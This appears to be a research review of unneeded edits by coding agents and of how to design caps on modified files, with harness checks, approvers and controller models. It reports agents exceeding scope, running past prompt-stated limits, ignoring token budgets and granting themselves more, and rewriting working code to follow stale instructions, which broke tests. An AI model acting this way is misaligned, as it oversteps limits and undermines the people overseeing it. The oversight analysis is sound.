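A code necessity of 0.887 means that, in the average patch, 11% of the code blocks are not needed to pass the tests. This average understates how common unneeded code is, because many patches have only one code block. When the blocks from all the patches are pooled, 3,987 of roughly 15,200 are unneeded, or 26%. The pooled share for developers is 33%. Agents left about 0.6 unneeded code blocks per patch on SWE-bench Verified, and at least 3.8 on the much larger DeepSWE tasks.

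The benchmarks also count different kinds of edits as extra. Goel and colleagues count every edit to a test and every other edited block that the tests do not need in order to pass.

| Kind of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |

Most of the remainder on SWE-bench Verified is comments and formatting. The benchmarks probably differ because DeepSWE tasks require whole features, which give an agent many more places to add code. A team can expect extra tests if it mostly requests small bug fixes and extra code if it requests features.

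Many of the extra tests are useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. However, some of the added tests mainly cover unneeded code. In patches with both new tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to names that appear only in the unneeded code.

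Counting test edits as unneeded would badly distort a comparison of models. On all blocks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 0.848 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.273. On code alone, Sonnet 5.5 scores 0.929 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.887. Most of the gap on all blocks arises because GPT-6.1 Sol edited tests in all 377 of its patches, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367.

These results come from GitHub's Copilot CLI, but the harness seems to make little difference to code necessity. Goel and colleagues compared patches by the same models on the same tasks in other harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, and average code necessity changed by at most 0.016. Most of these comparisons covered only one to three models. The study also leaves out failed runs, where agents may over-edit more.

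### A stricter check reverses the comparison with developers

A third of the developers' own code blocks look unneeded because benchmark tests don't check some of the behaviour they intended. The problem is worse on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where only about half of the code in the average developer patch is needed to pass the tests.

Goel and colleagues therefore built a stricter check from the small scripts that had shown a change in behaviour for 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. A block that the tests don't need still counts as needed if the developer's version behaves like the full patch. If the developer's version behaves like the patch without the block, the agent has added behaviour that the developer's version lacks.

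| Result for the agents' 3,559 tested blocks | Share |
|---|---|
| Developer's version behaves like the full patch | 35.5% |
| Developer's version behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or the developer's version matches neither | 8.5% |
| No difference in behaviour | 11.5% |

The stricter check raises average code necessity from 0.864 to 0.970 for developers, but only from 0.887 to 0.925 for agents, so agents go from leading by 2.3 percentage points to trailing by 4.5. Under this check, 12 of the 18 models score significantly below developers, and none scores above them.

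This check favours developers by design because it uses the developer patch as the standard for correct behaviour. A developer's block passes if it changes behaviour in any way the scripts can detect, while an agent's block has to match the developer's choices, even on inputs the issue may not mention. Some of the 4.5-point deficit must come from this difference.

Goel and colleagues also tried a rule that treats agents and developers alike, counting any change in behaviour as needed. Under this rule, agents score 0.978 and developers 0.970. But it also counts changes in behaviour that nobody requested as needed, and these are a large part of what people mean by over-editing.

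The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents over-edit more than developers, but it gives firmer evidence of how much agents over-edit. The 44.6% in the table is 1,586 blocks, or about one for every four patches, that changed the program in ways neither the tests nor the developer patch required. Nobody has yet asked human reviewers which of these blocks they would remove.

### When size misleads

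Goel and colleagues compared their removal test with block size as ways to find code outside every function the developers had touched. Such code is more likely to be excess, though it isn't always. They scored how well each signal separated these blocks from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The removal test scored 0.718 and block size scored 0.478, so size didn't help find them. The removal test was still far from precise, since only 43% of the blocks it flagged were outside those functions.

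The size of a whole patch can be misleading in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol write almost the same amount of code relative to developers, with ratios of 0.86 and 0.84, but their code necessity differs, at 0.922 and 0.887.

Across all 18 models, however, the two measures agree closely once tests and documentation are excluded. In the published figures, the ratio of a model's code lines to the developers' correlates at about −0.95 with code necessity, so models that write more code also tend to have a larger share of unneeded code. Without the three Gemini Flash models, which are extreme on both measures, the correlation is still about −0.74. Counting code lines is therefore a reasonable way to compare models, although it can't identify which lines to remove from a particular patch.

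## Which steps of an agent's work produce unneeded edits

An agent that edits code to explore could easily leave unneeded edits in its patch. For example, it might guess where a bug is, change the code there and run the tests, which still fail. It then changes code somewhere else, and the tests pass. If it never undoes the first change, it submits both.

In successful runs, trial and error rarely leaves unneeded edits in the submitted patch. Agents write most of their unneeded code while writing the fix itself. During trial and error, an agent still spends time and tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for) on edits and scripts that it later discards. That discarded work is called churn, and the unneeded edits that remain in the submitted patch are called residue. A remedy can reduce one without changing the other.

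### What the agent was doing when it wrote each block

To check whether exploration caused the unneeded edits, Goel and colleagues labelled the purpose of the step that last changed each block of a patch. Debug steps include exploring, reproducing the bug, and probing, which means adding debugging output or changing code to test a guess. Fix steps make the change that the agent presents as its solution. Refine steps revise that fix after a test result or the agent's own review, and cleanup steps undo earlier changes.

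Two fixed rules labelled the clearest steps. A step that created a file counted as reproducing the bug if the agent ran the file within three steps. An edit that added only print, logging or breakpoint lines counted as a probe. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the remaining steps using the issue, a summary of earlier steps, the edit and the agent's own account of it.

Before the main experiments, the researchers registered a prediction that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging. They would treat the prediction as supported if debug steps had written at least 40% of the unneeded blocks. If the share was below 15%, they would drop the prediction and look for causes in how models are trained.

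On SWE-bench Verified the result was 25.7%, between the two thresholds. But 4,676 of the 4,898 unneeded blocks from debug steps were changes to test files, which the agents had written as regression tests before the fix. These blocks count as unneeded regardless of quality, so an agent that sensibly writes its test first appears to make unnecessary edits. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, 83% came from fix steps and only 154 (3.9%), spread across 55 patches, came from debug steps.

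In the table, "share" is the fraction of all unneeded code that came from each kind of step, and "rate" is how often code from that kind of step was unneeded.

| Purpose of the step | Share, SWE-bench Verified | Rate, SWE-bench Verified | Share, DeepSWE | Rate, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | 83% | 25% | 72% | 24% |
| Refine | 11% | 29% | 22% | 27% |
| Probe | 3% | 40% | 2% | 14% |
| Reproduce | 1% | 30% | 1% | 30% |
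| Clean up | 2% | 53% | 2% | 15% |

On SWE-bench Verified, code from a probe was unneeded more often than code from a fix, as the exploration account would predict. But only 411 of the roughly 15,190 code blocks in the final patches came from probing or reproducing.

The prediction fails only if test edits are excluded, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they had not planned to exclude them when they registered it. They made the change after a pilot with two models showed that most extra edits were test edits. Separating test edits from other edits seems right, since the benchmark cannot be used to judge them.

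### How much trial and error the labels miss

The labels define exploration narrowly. Suppose the agent in the parse_date example adds the type check believing it will fix the bug. The test still fails, so the agent then adds the real fix and leaves the check in place. The check came from trial and error, but it may well count as fix code because the agent meant it as the fix. A block that began as an experiment also counts as fix code if the agent revised it during a fix step.

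If refine steps are included, trial and error's share of the unneeded code rises to 14.8% on SWE-bench Verified, just under the lower threshold, and to about 26% on DeepSWE. Repeated editing and testing therefore produces a noticeable part of the unneeded code when the task is a large feature. Even on those tasks, code from refine steps is unneeded only slightly more often than code from fix steps.

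Nobody has checked the labels by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 10,000 steps and agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol in 89.1% of cases on whether a step was debugging. In the most common disagreement, Opus 5.5 labelled a step as a fix and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled it as reproducing the bug. Using Opus 5.5's label for these steps would make the debug share even smaller. For the debug share to reach even 15%, about 440 more of the unneeded code blocks would have to come from mislabelled debug steps.

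These figures cover only successful runs in Copilot CLI, so they also exclude runs in which an agent made a series of bad guesses and never recovered.

### Work that leaves no trace in the patch

Agents often keep editing after they have a working solution. In 4,860 of the SWE-bench Verified runs, the agent's own tests all passed at some point, and in 62% of those runs it kept editing. Goel and colleagues examined 2,939 such runs in which the patch at that point already solved the task. The later edits cancelled each other out in 1,259 runs, touched only tests, documentation or configuration in 1,472, and changed source code in only 208. Stopping when the tests first passed would have removed only about 2% of the code blocks, so most of the unneeded code was already there.

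Scripts are another form of churn. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, studied 1,200 runs on 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source harness that works through shell commands, with Sonnet 4.6 and two other models. They found that agents often write almost the same script again. A new script of at least five lines counted as a repeat of an earlier one if

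lines in both scripts ÷ lines in either script ≥ 0.60

Two ten-line scripts with eight lines in common score 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67, so the later one is a repeat.

With Mini-SWE-Agent, repeated scripts occurred in 51% to 68% of tasks, depending on the model, and accounted for 8% to 10% of the cost. With Claude Code, they occurred in 21% of tasks and accounted for 1% of the cost. Between 40% and 49% of repeats came immediately after the script they resembled, typically because the agent had rewritten a whole script to change a few lines. In one Django task, Claude Code wrote four similar test scripts and ran the same test eight times without changing its patch, repeatedly getting the same error. These scripts and test runs accounted for about 10% of the task's cost. The waste would not show up in the resolve rate, because the final patch passed, or in the patch size, because the scripts were never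 files in the project.

Claude Code's built-in instructions include the line "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." Most of the scripts Claude Code repeated were typed into a command and never saved. Mini-SWE-Agent, which has no such instruction, also rewrote saved files. The instruction seems to have moved some repetition out of files and into commands, which leave nothing for the agent to reuse. This wasn't a controlled test, because Claude Code also has better editing tools, which probably help explain why it repeats itself less. But a cap that counts new files could push agents towards unsaved scripts in the same way.

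Hu and colleagues also wrote seven general rules for agents, such as saving and revising a script instead of writing a similar one, and rerunning a test only when there is a reason to. The rules cut costs by 8% to 42% in six of eight combinations of agent and benchmark. The resolve rate fell by more than the normal variation between runs in only one combination, where it dropped 1.5 percentage points. The researchers didn't measure unneeded edits in the final patches, so the savings are evidence about churn only.

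The proposed remedies can reduce different kinds of waste. A cap on the number of files in the submitted patch limits residue, but the agent can still make and undo any number of edits before submitting. A cap that counts every edit as it happens can limit churn too. Requiring the agent to read first might prevent some wrong guesses, which would mostly reduce churn because wrong guesses seldom remain in the final patch. Pruning begins after the agent has finished, so it can only reduce residue.

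Telling an agent to undo its failed experiments turns leftover code into churn. The patch gets smaller, but the agent has already spent tokens on the edits. Goel and colleagues drafted such an instruction, with commands to save a checkpoint before an exploratory edit and restore it afterwards, but never ran it. In the runs they studied, removing all the code left over from debug steps would have eliminated at most 3.9% of the unneeded code.

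### Failed runs

Failed runs are harder to study because the removal test only works on patches that pass. The next best evidence is how much agents edit when they fail. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on 199 tasks in Scorch, a software library for computing with large arrays of numbers. Nearly all the tasks involved adding new features. A run passed if the project's existing tests and any tests the agent had added all passed.

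The table gives the median for each agent's passed and failed runs.

| Model | Lines changed, passed | Lines changed, failed | Edits made, passed | Edits made, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 808 | 897 | 11 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 800 | 690 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 693 | 774 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 591 | 854 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 485 | 758 | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 324 | 418 | 8 | 12 |
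| Qwen3-Coder | 334 | 518 | 11 | 12 |

Six of the seven agents changed more lines when they failed. The failed tasks may have needed larger changes, so Yan and Kjolstad use the number of edits to help distinguish larger tasks from repeated revision. Qwen3-Coder changed 55% more lines on failed runs with almost the same number of edits, which suggests larger tasks. The three GPT models and Gemini also made more edits on failed runs, which suggests repeated revision.

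That is the best sign so far of agents floundering through edits, but it doesn't show that they edited when they should have read. GPT-5.3-Codex also searched and read more on failed runs, averaging 41 read calls compared with 26 on successful ones, though its edits grew faster than its reading.

The benchmark's rules make the pattern harder to interpret. The task descriptions included an instruction not to run the test suite, so most of this revision probably wasn't a response to failing tests. A larger patch with more tests also has more ways to fail. In one run, Opus 4.7 changed about 1,400 lines and added 79 tests. The run failed because one of the new tests failed, although the other 78 and all 283 existing tests passed.

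### Code that another model wrote

Models may also make larger edits when the code isn't in their own style. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write their own versions of functions from open-source Rust projects, and kept the versions that passed the existing tests. Each model then edited its own version and the other models' versions to make a change taken from a real pull request.

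The researchers counted how many characters each edit changed, after standardising the formatting and removing comments. For each task they set the smallest of the five models' edits to 0 and the largest to 1. The four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of those differences were statistically significant. Qwen3.5 35B, for example, averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the others' code. In one case Olmo 3 7B made the requested change to a function by Qwen3.5 but also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`.

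This is decent evidence that who wrote the code affects how these models edit it, but it doesn't show that every extra character was unneeded. The comparison includes edits that failed their tests, and Olmo 3 7B passed all the tests on only 12% to 24% of tasks. Some large edits may have been failed attempts at the change rather than restyling. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model in the study, showed no preference for its own code, so the effect may not carry over to the models that most coding agents use. The models also worked on single functions, without tools.

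Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 7B to make smaller edits. Its reward multiplied a score for building and passing tests by a score for edit size:

Size score = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × D(model) ÷ D(developer))

Here D is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). An edit scores 0.75 if its D equals that of the developer's edit, and about 0.50 if its D is three times as large. This is a soft budget because larger edits receive less reward but are not blocked.

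Training cut the average edit size by more than half on code from every model, from 0.45–0.54 to 0.15–0.24 on a similar 0-to-1 scale. Edits were also smaller on tasks the model solved both before and after training. The share of edits that passed every test fell from 24% to 20% on Olmo's own code but rose on code from the other four models. The trained model sometimes changed too little, returning about 20% of functions unchanged and often failing to carry a required renaming through the code. Prompting the untrained model for minimal edits made its edits slightly smaller on code from three of the models and larger on code from the other two.

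### Outdated instruction files

An agent can also make unneeded edits because it is following outdated instructions. Many projects have a file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that lists conventions for agents to follow. If the developers change a convention and forget to update the file, its instructions will contradict the code.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file conflicted with the code. In one, the file specified print statements while the code used logging. They asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project. When the agents had to choose between the file's convention and the code's, they followed the file 90% of the time.

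Codex CLI went further in 20 of its 80 runs and rewrote working code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, Codex CLI replaced a set of named constants with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import the constants. Failures like this would not appear in the step-by-step results from Goel and colleagues, which cover only successful patches.

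Claude Code never rewrote existing code. Although it noticed the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, it usually wrote its new code the outdated way, so reading the code first would not have solved the problem. Xu and Wu think this happened because the harness presents the file as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a file cannot take control of the agent.

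The one-in-four rewrite rate comes from projects designed to contain several conflicts each, so it is not an estimate for ordinary work. Outdated instruction files are common, however. Xu and Wu cite a study of 356 public repositories in which a checker found that 23% had instruction files referring to missing code.

One tested remedy was a sentence in the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report the conflict. With that sentence, the agents followed the code in 91% of their choices, up from 4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

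## How a cap on modified files is designed

The designer of a rule such as "change at most three files" also has to decide what counts as a changed file, how to set the limit, when the harness checks the count, and what the agent may do once it reaches the limit.

No published experiment appears to have compared the same agent with and without a hard cap on modified files. The evidence on design comes from practitioners, limits in existing products, and experiments on related limits, such as lists of permitted files and token budgets.

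### What counts towards the limit

The simplest cap counts distinct files, so ten edits to one file count once. GitHub uses this unit in Agentic Workflows, its system for running coding agents automatically. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, a pull request may change at most 100 files by default, and the patch may not exceed 1,024 kilobytes. Other units suit particular kinds of project. tfaction, a tool for managing infrastructure code, can limit how many root modules (separately managed parts of the configuration) one pull request changes. suzuki-shunsuke's *Limiting the Number of Root Modules Changed in a Single PR* explains that changing many modules at once makes review difficult and triggers many unnecessary automated checks.

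A limit on lines can count additions, additions plus deletions, or the difference between them. The difference is a poor choice, because rewriting lines in place leaves it at zero. Counting only additions lets an agent delete working code without using any of the limit.

Test files need their own allowance, separate from the cap on other files. If they count toward the same cap, an agent can stay under it by leaving out regression tests that many teams want. If they don't count at all, the cap doesn't limit the largest group of extra edits on SWE-bench Verified.

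Generated files are easier to handle because nobody writes them by hand. Adding one dependency can make a tool rewrite a lock file, which records the exact version of every package a project uses. GitHub lets a team remove generated files from the patch before it becomes a pull request.

The designer must also decide whether a file still counts toward the budget after the agent undoes its edit. Suppose an agent with a three-file budget tries a fix in the wrong file and then restores it. If the harness counts every file the agent has ever modified, the agent can modify only two others. If the harness compares the current files with the originals, the restored file no longer counts. This second method is better when the aim is a smaller patch, because it gives the agent a reason to undo unneeded edits.

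### Where the number comes from

In *Eager Agents*, the developer nibzard gives three files, 100 added lines and ten minutes as an example of a fixed budget. The post describes an agent that was supposed to add support for one more service to an open-source project. It opened a pull request that changed ten files and added 454 lines, including tests, documentation and a changelog entry. The code was good, but nibzard made five further commits to remove files and simplify the rest. *Linear @Cursor cloud agent (Sonnet 4.5) makes overly broad edits*, a complaint on the user forum for the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that changed 18 files for a task that needed one or two. Almost any small limit would have caught both cases.

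GitHub's default limit of 100 files would have caught neither. It can stop a runaway agent, but it is far too high to prevent ordinary over-editing.

A small fixed limit has the opposite problem. In *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow developers' working rules, the developers' own patches change one or two files in 213 of the 358 tasks and more than four in 58. A limit of three files is therefore higher than necessary for most tasks and too low for the developers' solution in at least 16% of them.

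Matching the limit to the task would help only if someone can estimate how many files the task needs. Searching for the old name gives nearly the exact number for a rename, but no such search exists for a bug with an unknown cause. Past developer patches are also an imperfect guide. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) looked at 13 issues that developers had fixed by changing several files. The repair system Agentless passed the tests on 12 of them by editing only one file.

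Instead of setting a number, a cap can list the files the agent may modify, which also prevents it from using its permitted edits on the wrong files. nibzard suggests including the list in the request, along with what the agent should leave alone. Explyt's *Edit Scope* describes an enforced version in a coding assistant. The user marks files or folders, and the agent can read anything but can write only to existing files within the marked area.

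Writing the list can be hard. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes an early agent whose users had to select all the files in scope with a search command. A broad search gave the model more text than it could handle, and a narrow one left out code it needed. The agent handled one-line changes and configuration switches well, but it often ran out of turns on changes that spread through a project, such as altering a public method and then everything that calls it.

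Another model can write the list instead. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tried this on 40 tasks in a company's repository. For each task, a separate agent proposed which files the coding agent could edit, had to edit, should only read, and had to leave alone. The coding agent received the list as advice, and nothing enforced it.

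| Result over 40 tasks | Request only | Request and list |
|---|---|---|
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Fully acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |

A cap could not have produced the drop in omitted edits, because it does not alert an agent to overlooked files. The list also shows the agent where to look, so part of the improvement probably comes from better search. Eun and colleagues ran each task only once per condition and judged the patches without running the project's full test suite. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the list was too narrow.

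### When the harness checks

A check at submission is the hardest to evade. In GitHub's design, the agent finishes its work and a separate job, with its own permissions, turns the changes into a pull request. If the patch has too many files, the job fails with a message that gives the exact count and the setting to change. It doesn't matter whether the agent used an editing tool or a shell command, because the job examines the result. The drawback is that the agent may already have spent its whole session on a patch that is too large. The limit also applies to each pull request separately, so a workflow that allows three per run could submit up to 300 files. (The default is one.)

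Spotify also checked scope before opening a pull request, but it used a language model as a judge instead of a numeric limit. The judge compared the patch with the original request and could veto it. Spotify reported in December 2025 that the judge had vetoed about a quarter of several thousand sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. After a veto, the agent corrected itself half the time. Spotify had not measured how often the vetoes were right. InfoQ's *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (2026) reports that the company later removed the judge, which was too rigid and had blocked valid changes. By then, better models and verification steps in the prompt were enough.

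Checks can also run between stages. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a set-up for Claude Code in which each task names the files it may change. After each group of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds an undeclared change. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of them. Most of the changes came from the researchers' requests during the run or from the surrounding software, so the agent may have had good reason to continue. Still, the rule worked only if the agent applied it. Abdo and Brom also cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which loops ran past limits stated only in the prompt, once reaching 67 iterations against a limit of 30.

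Checking at every write gives the earliest warning, while the agent can still change its plan. The harness code can be short:

```
limit = 3
original = copy of the project before the agent starts

changed_files():
    return files that differ from original, except generated files

before_write(path, new_content):
    n = number of changed files if this write goes ahead
    if n <= limit:
        allow the write
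    else:
        refuse it and tell the agent:
            "Limit reached. Files already changed: [names].
             Undo a change, request more files, or stop and report."

after_shell_command(copy_from_before_command):
    if count(changed_files()) > limit:
        restore copy_from_before_command
        tell the agent the same thing
```

The first edit to a file counts as one modification toward the cap. Later edits to that file don't count, and restoring its original content removes it from the count. Moving a file counts as two modifications, since one path disappears and another appears. The last part of the design covers shell commands, such as a formatter that rewrites every file in the project.

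Users can build some of this themselves. Claude Code supports hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set points, and Anthropic's guide describes using them to block edits to protected files. A hook that counts modified files could enforce a cap in the same way, provided the agent cannot edit the hook or the stored limit.

A check at every write can also block harmless temporary work. Under a limit of three files, an agent could not add a logging line to four files, run the program once and then remove the lines. A check at commit or submission would allow this.

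### A bug fix and a rename under the same limit

Suppose a user asks for the parse_date bug fix under this cap, and the fix needs one line in dates.py. The agent makes the fix, adds a regression test in test_dates.py, and tidies an unrelated helper in format.py. Because the cap counts files in the order the agent reaches them, the harness allows all three changes, including the unrequested one in format.py, and then refuses a changelog entry that the project may well require.

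The next request is to rename parse_date to parse_iso_date. The function is defined in dates.py and used in five other modules and a test file, so the rename requires changes to seven files. The agent changes the definition and two of the modules, and then the harness blocks the edit to the fourth file. The project is now broken because four files still refer to parse_date, which no longer exists. The outcome depends on the harness's response.

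| Response at the fourth file | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Refuse, with no way to extend | The agent undoes the rename, submits it broken, or adds a line to dates.py that keeps the old name working |
| Demand a reason | The agent lists the four files that still use the old name, and a search can confirm this |
| Ask a person | One approval raises the limit to seven, but an unattended run has to wait |
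| Stop and report | A person receives an unfinished rename and a list of what remains |

The agent would avoid most of this problem by searching for the old name before editing and asking at the start to modify seven files. The function would then not be left half-renamed. A cap could require such a request whenever the agent expects to exceed the limit.

### Who may raise the limit

If agents have no way to extend a limit, enforcing it can make them succeed less often. In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), pairs of agents added features to the same Python project. In one version, a planning model declared in advance which regions of which files each agent could change, and the harness ended the run if an agent wrote anywhere else. This stopped 46 of 90 runs. When the two features did not conflict, both worked in 5 of 45 runs, compared with 18 of 45 without restrictions.

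In 45 of the 46 stopped runs, the agent was writing to a file that the plan already included, but outside the declared regions. Fifteen of these writes were within ten lines of a declared region. A plan that listed whole files would have allowed all 45, so the result is mainly evidence against very fine limits that cannot be amended.

Existing designs differ in how they handle changes that need to exceed the cap. nibzard would have the agent report what it has done and what is left, and suggests that teams require explicit approval for pull requests that exceed their declared scope. tfaction makes the automated checks fail, and the author must then split the change or raise the limit. Splitting works badly for a rename because the project stays broken until the last part is applied, unless the old name keeps working. GitHub has a separate rule for sensitive files, such as dependency lists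 and agent instructions. It blocks changes to them by default, but a team can have the system open an issue so that a person decides. Eun and colleagues raise the possibility of letting the agent extend its own boundary and record a reason.

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* is evidence against that last option, although it tested limits on tokens rather than files. Ramp, a maker of expense management software, ran GPT-5.4 in Mini-SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified tasks with a budget of 50,000 tokens each. The prompt showed a running count and warned that exceeding the budget would fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget, and neither token use nor success rates changed noticeably. Grading the agent on how few tokens it used had no visible effect either. Ramp then provided a tool for requesting more tokens, which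 the agent never used in over 5,000 turns.

Ramp then made the agent decide at the limit whether to give itself more tokens. It did so 97% of the time when the prompt presented approval as the default, and 79% when the wording was neutral. That is a large difference, given that the wording had nothing to do with the state of the work. The high approval rates are less surprising, since the agent's instructions were to finish the task and it faced no penalty for using extra tokens.

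Ramp's alternative was to pause the agent and have a second model, the controller, decide whether to allow more tokens. Ramp gave the controller the task, the tokens used, the files modified, and the tests and commands run, but not the agent's assessment of its progress. Ramp tested six controllers on 100 tasks that had hit the limit. Half of these would have succeeded with more tokens, so random guessing would be right half the time. Approval scored 1 if the task would succeed and 0 if it would fail, while denial always scored ½, so a controller should approve only when it estimates a better than even chance of success.

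In some trials the prompt also included a recommendation from "a colleague", which was either right or wrong.

| Controller | Correct, no advice | Correct, right advice | Correct, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 90% | 34% |

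Without advice, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. All six made the right decision every time when Ramp told them the task's actual chance of success, so they understood the scoring rule but could not judge the work. (Ramp writes that four of the controllers approved in almost every case. Its own accuracy figures imply that those four approved only 53% to 59% of the time.)

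A separate approver thus removes the agent's conflict of interest, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. It may judge requests for more files better than requests for more tokens, because it is hard to predict whether an unfinished task will succeed, while a search can show whether a fourth file still uses the old function name. The approver should probably see that search result and not the agent's argument for editing the file, because advice easily swayed most of Ramp's controllers.

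### What a file cap misses and encourages

A file cap does not limit over-editing within a file. An agent can rewrite all 800 lines of dates.py to fix one of them and still have modified only one of the three files allowed. GPT-5.4's 60-line repair of an off-by-one error, for example, was all inside one function. A line limit would block such rewrites, but it would also block a long new function that the task requires.

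The cap may also change where an agent puts code. If a new feature belongs in its own module but the agent has reached the cap, the easiest solution is to add the feature to a file it has already changed. The patch then satisfies the cap, but the project is harder to maintain. Banning new files has the same effect. In the survey *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), developers asked for a refactoring tool that has an adjustable limit on patch size and creates no new files without approval. Approval is safer than a ban because some new files are necessary.

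Unfinished changes are a more serious risk, since agents already leave them on large tasks. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) compared patches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 with developer patches on refactoring tasks, which restructure code without changing what it does. Ninety per cent of the developer patches changed about 20 files or fewer, while 90% of the agents' patches changed about ten or fewer. The agents often found and edited the central files but did not update callers, configuration, documentation and tests. A low cap would give them another reason to stop early. A test suite would expose a missed caller only if it runs the affected code.

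### The closest test of a stated limit

ANCHOR comes closest to testing a file cap, but its limits are soft budgets written into the request. Its 2,836 rules, about eight per task, include 42 limits on the number of files and 84 on the number of lines. A program could check these limits after the run, but nothing prevented the agent from exceeding them.

Zhu, Lei and colleagues report results for file limits only as part of a wider category, scope and budgets, which also includes instructions such as "fix this bug only". Agents followed 66.6% of the rules in this category, which was among the better ones, compared with 41.0% of the rules on reporting. A language model classified the failures, and its most common label for those involving scope rules was "deprioritized", meaning that the agent seemed to notice the rule but put something else first. File limits may therefore get more attention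 than Ramp's token counter did, but a stated limit is still far from reliable.

Across 14 combinations of model and harness, adding all the rules raised the share of completed tasks by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with individual changes ranging from −4.1 to +4.5. These results provide little evidence about how a strict cap would affect task completion, because the instructions for generating the rules required limits that would not block the task. For a task whose developer patch changed two files, the instructions gave "at most 5 files" as a suitable limit.

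## What a cap costs in completed tasks

A hard cap makes some tasks impossible. If a share q(k) of tasks requires changes to more than k files, then under a cap of k files

Resolve rate ≤ 1 − q(k)

however good the agent is, unless someone can raise the limit. The actual loss is usually smaller than q(k), because the agent would have failed some of the large tasks anyway. Let s(k) be its uncapped resolve rate on the tasks that need more than k files. If the cap doesn't affect its work on the other tasks, then

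Loss = q(k) × s(k)

Suppose 30% of tasks require edits to more than three files, and the agent normally solves half of those. A three-file cap would then lower its overall completion rate by 15 percentage points.

### How many files tasks need

Developer patches give a rough count of the files each task needs. Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that 14% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified change more than one file (*Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*). In SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are larger, 86% of the 731 public tasks do. A cap of one file would therefore limit the resolve rate to about 86% on Verified and 14% on Pro.

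*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) compares these benchmarks with two sets of tasks built from developers' real sessions with coding agents, one from public projects and one from a company.

| Tasks | Mean files, without tests | Median files, without tests | Median files, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 5.1 | 4 | 5 |
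| Company sessions | 7.7 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Public sessions | 10.5 | 7 | 8 |

Half of the Pro tasks change at least four files besides tests, so a cap of three would limit the resolve rate there to about 50%. On Verified, the same cap would rule out very few tasks. *SWE-Journey* (2026) reports an average of 1.25 files per patch, or 0.25 beyond the first. Since 14% of patches have a second file, second files account for 0.14 of that, leaving 0.11 for third and later files. A patch with four or more files has at least two of these, so such patches make up at most 0.11 ÷ 2, or about 6%, of the tasks.

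A cap of nine files would not prevent any tasks from being completed on Verified, where every patch changes fewer than ten files according to *PatchRecall* (2026). It would probably prevent few on Pro, where *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports only about 20 to 30 tasks with ten or more files. That number may be too low, because the paper reports an average of 4.1 files, while later counts give 5.1.

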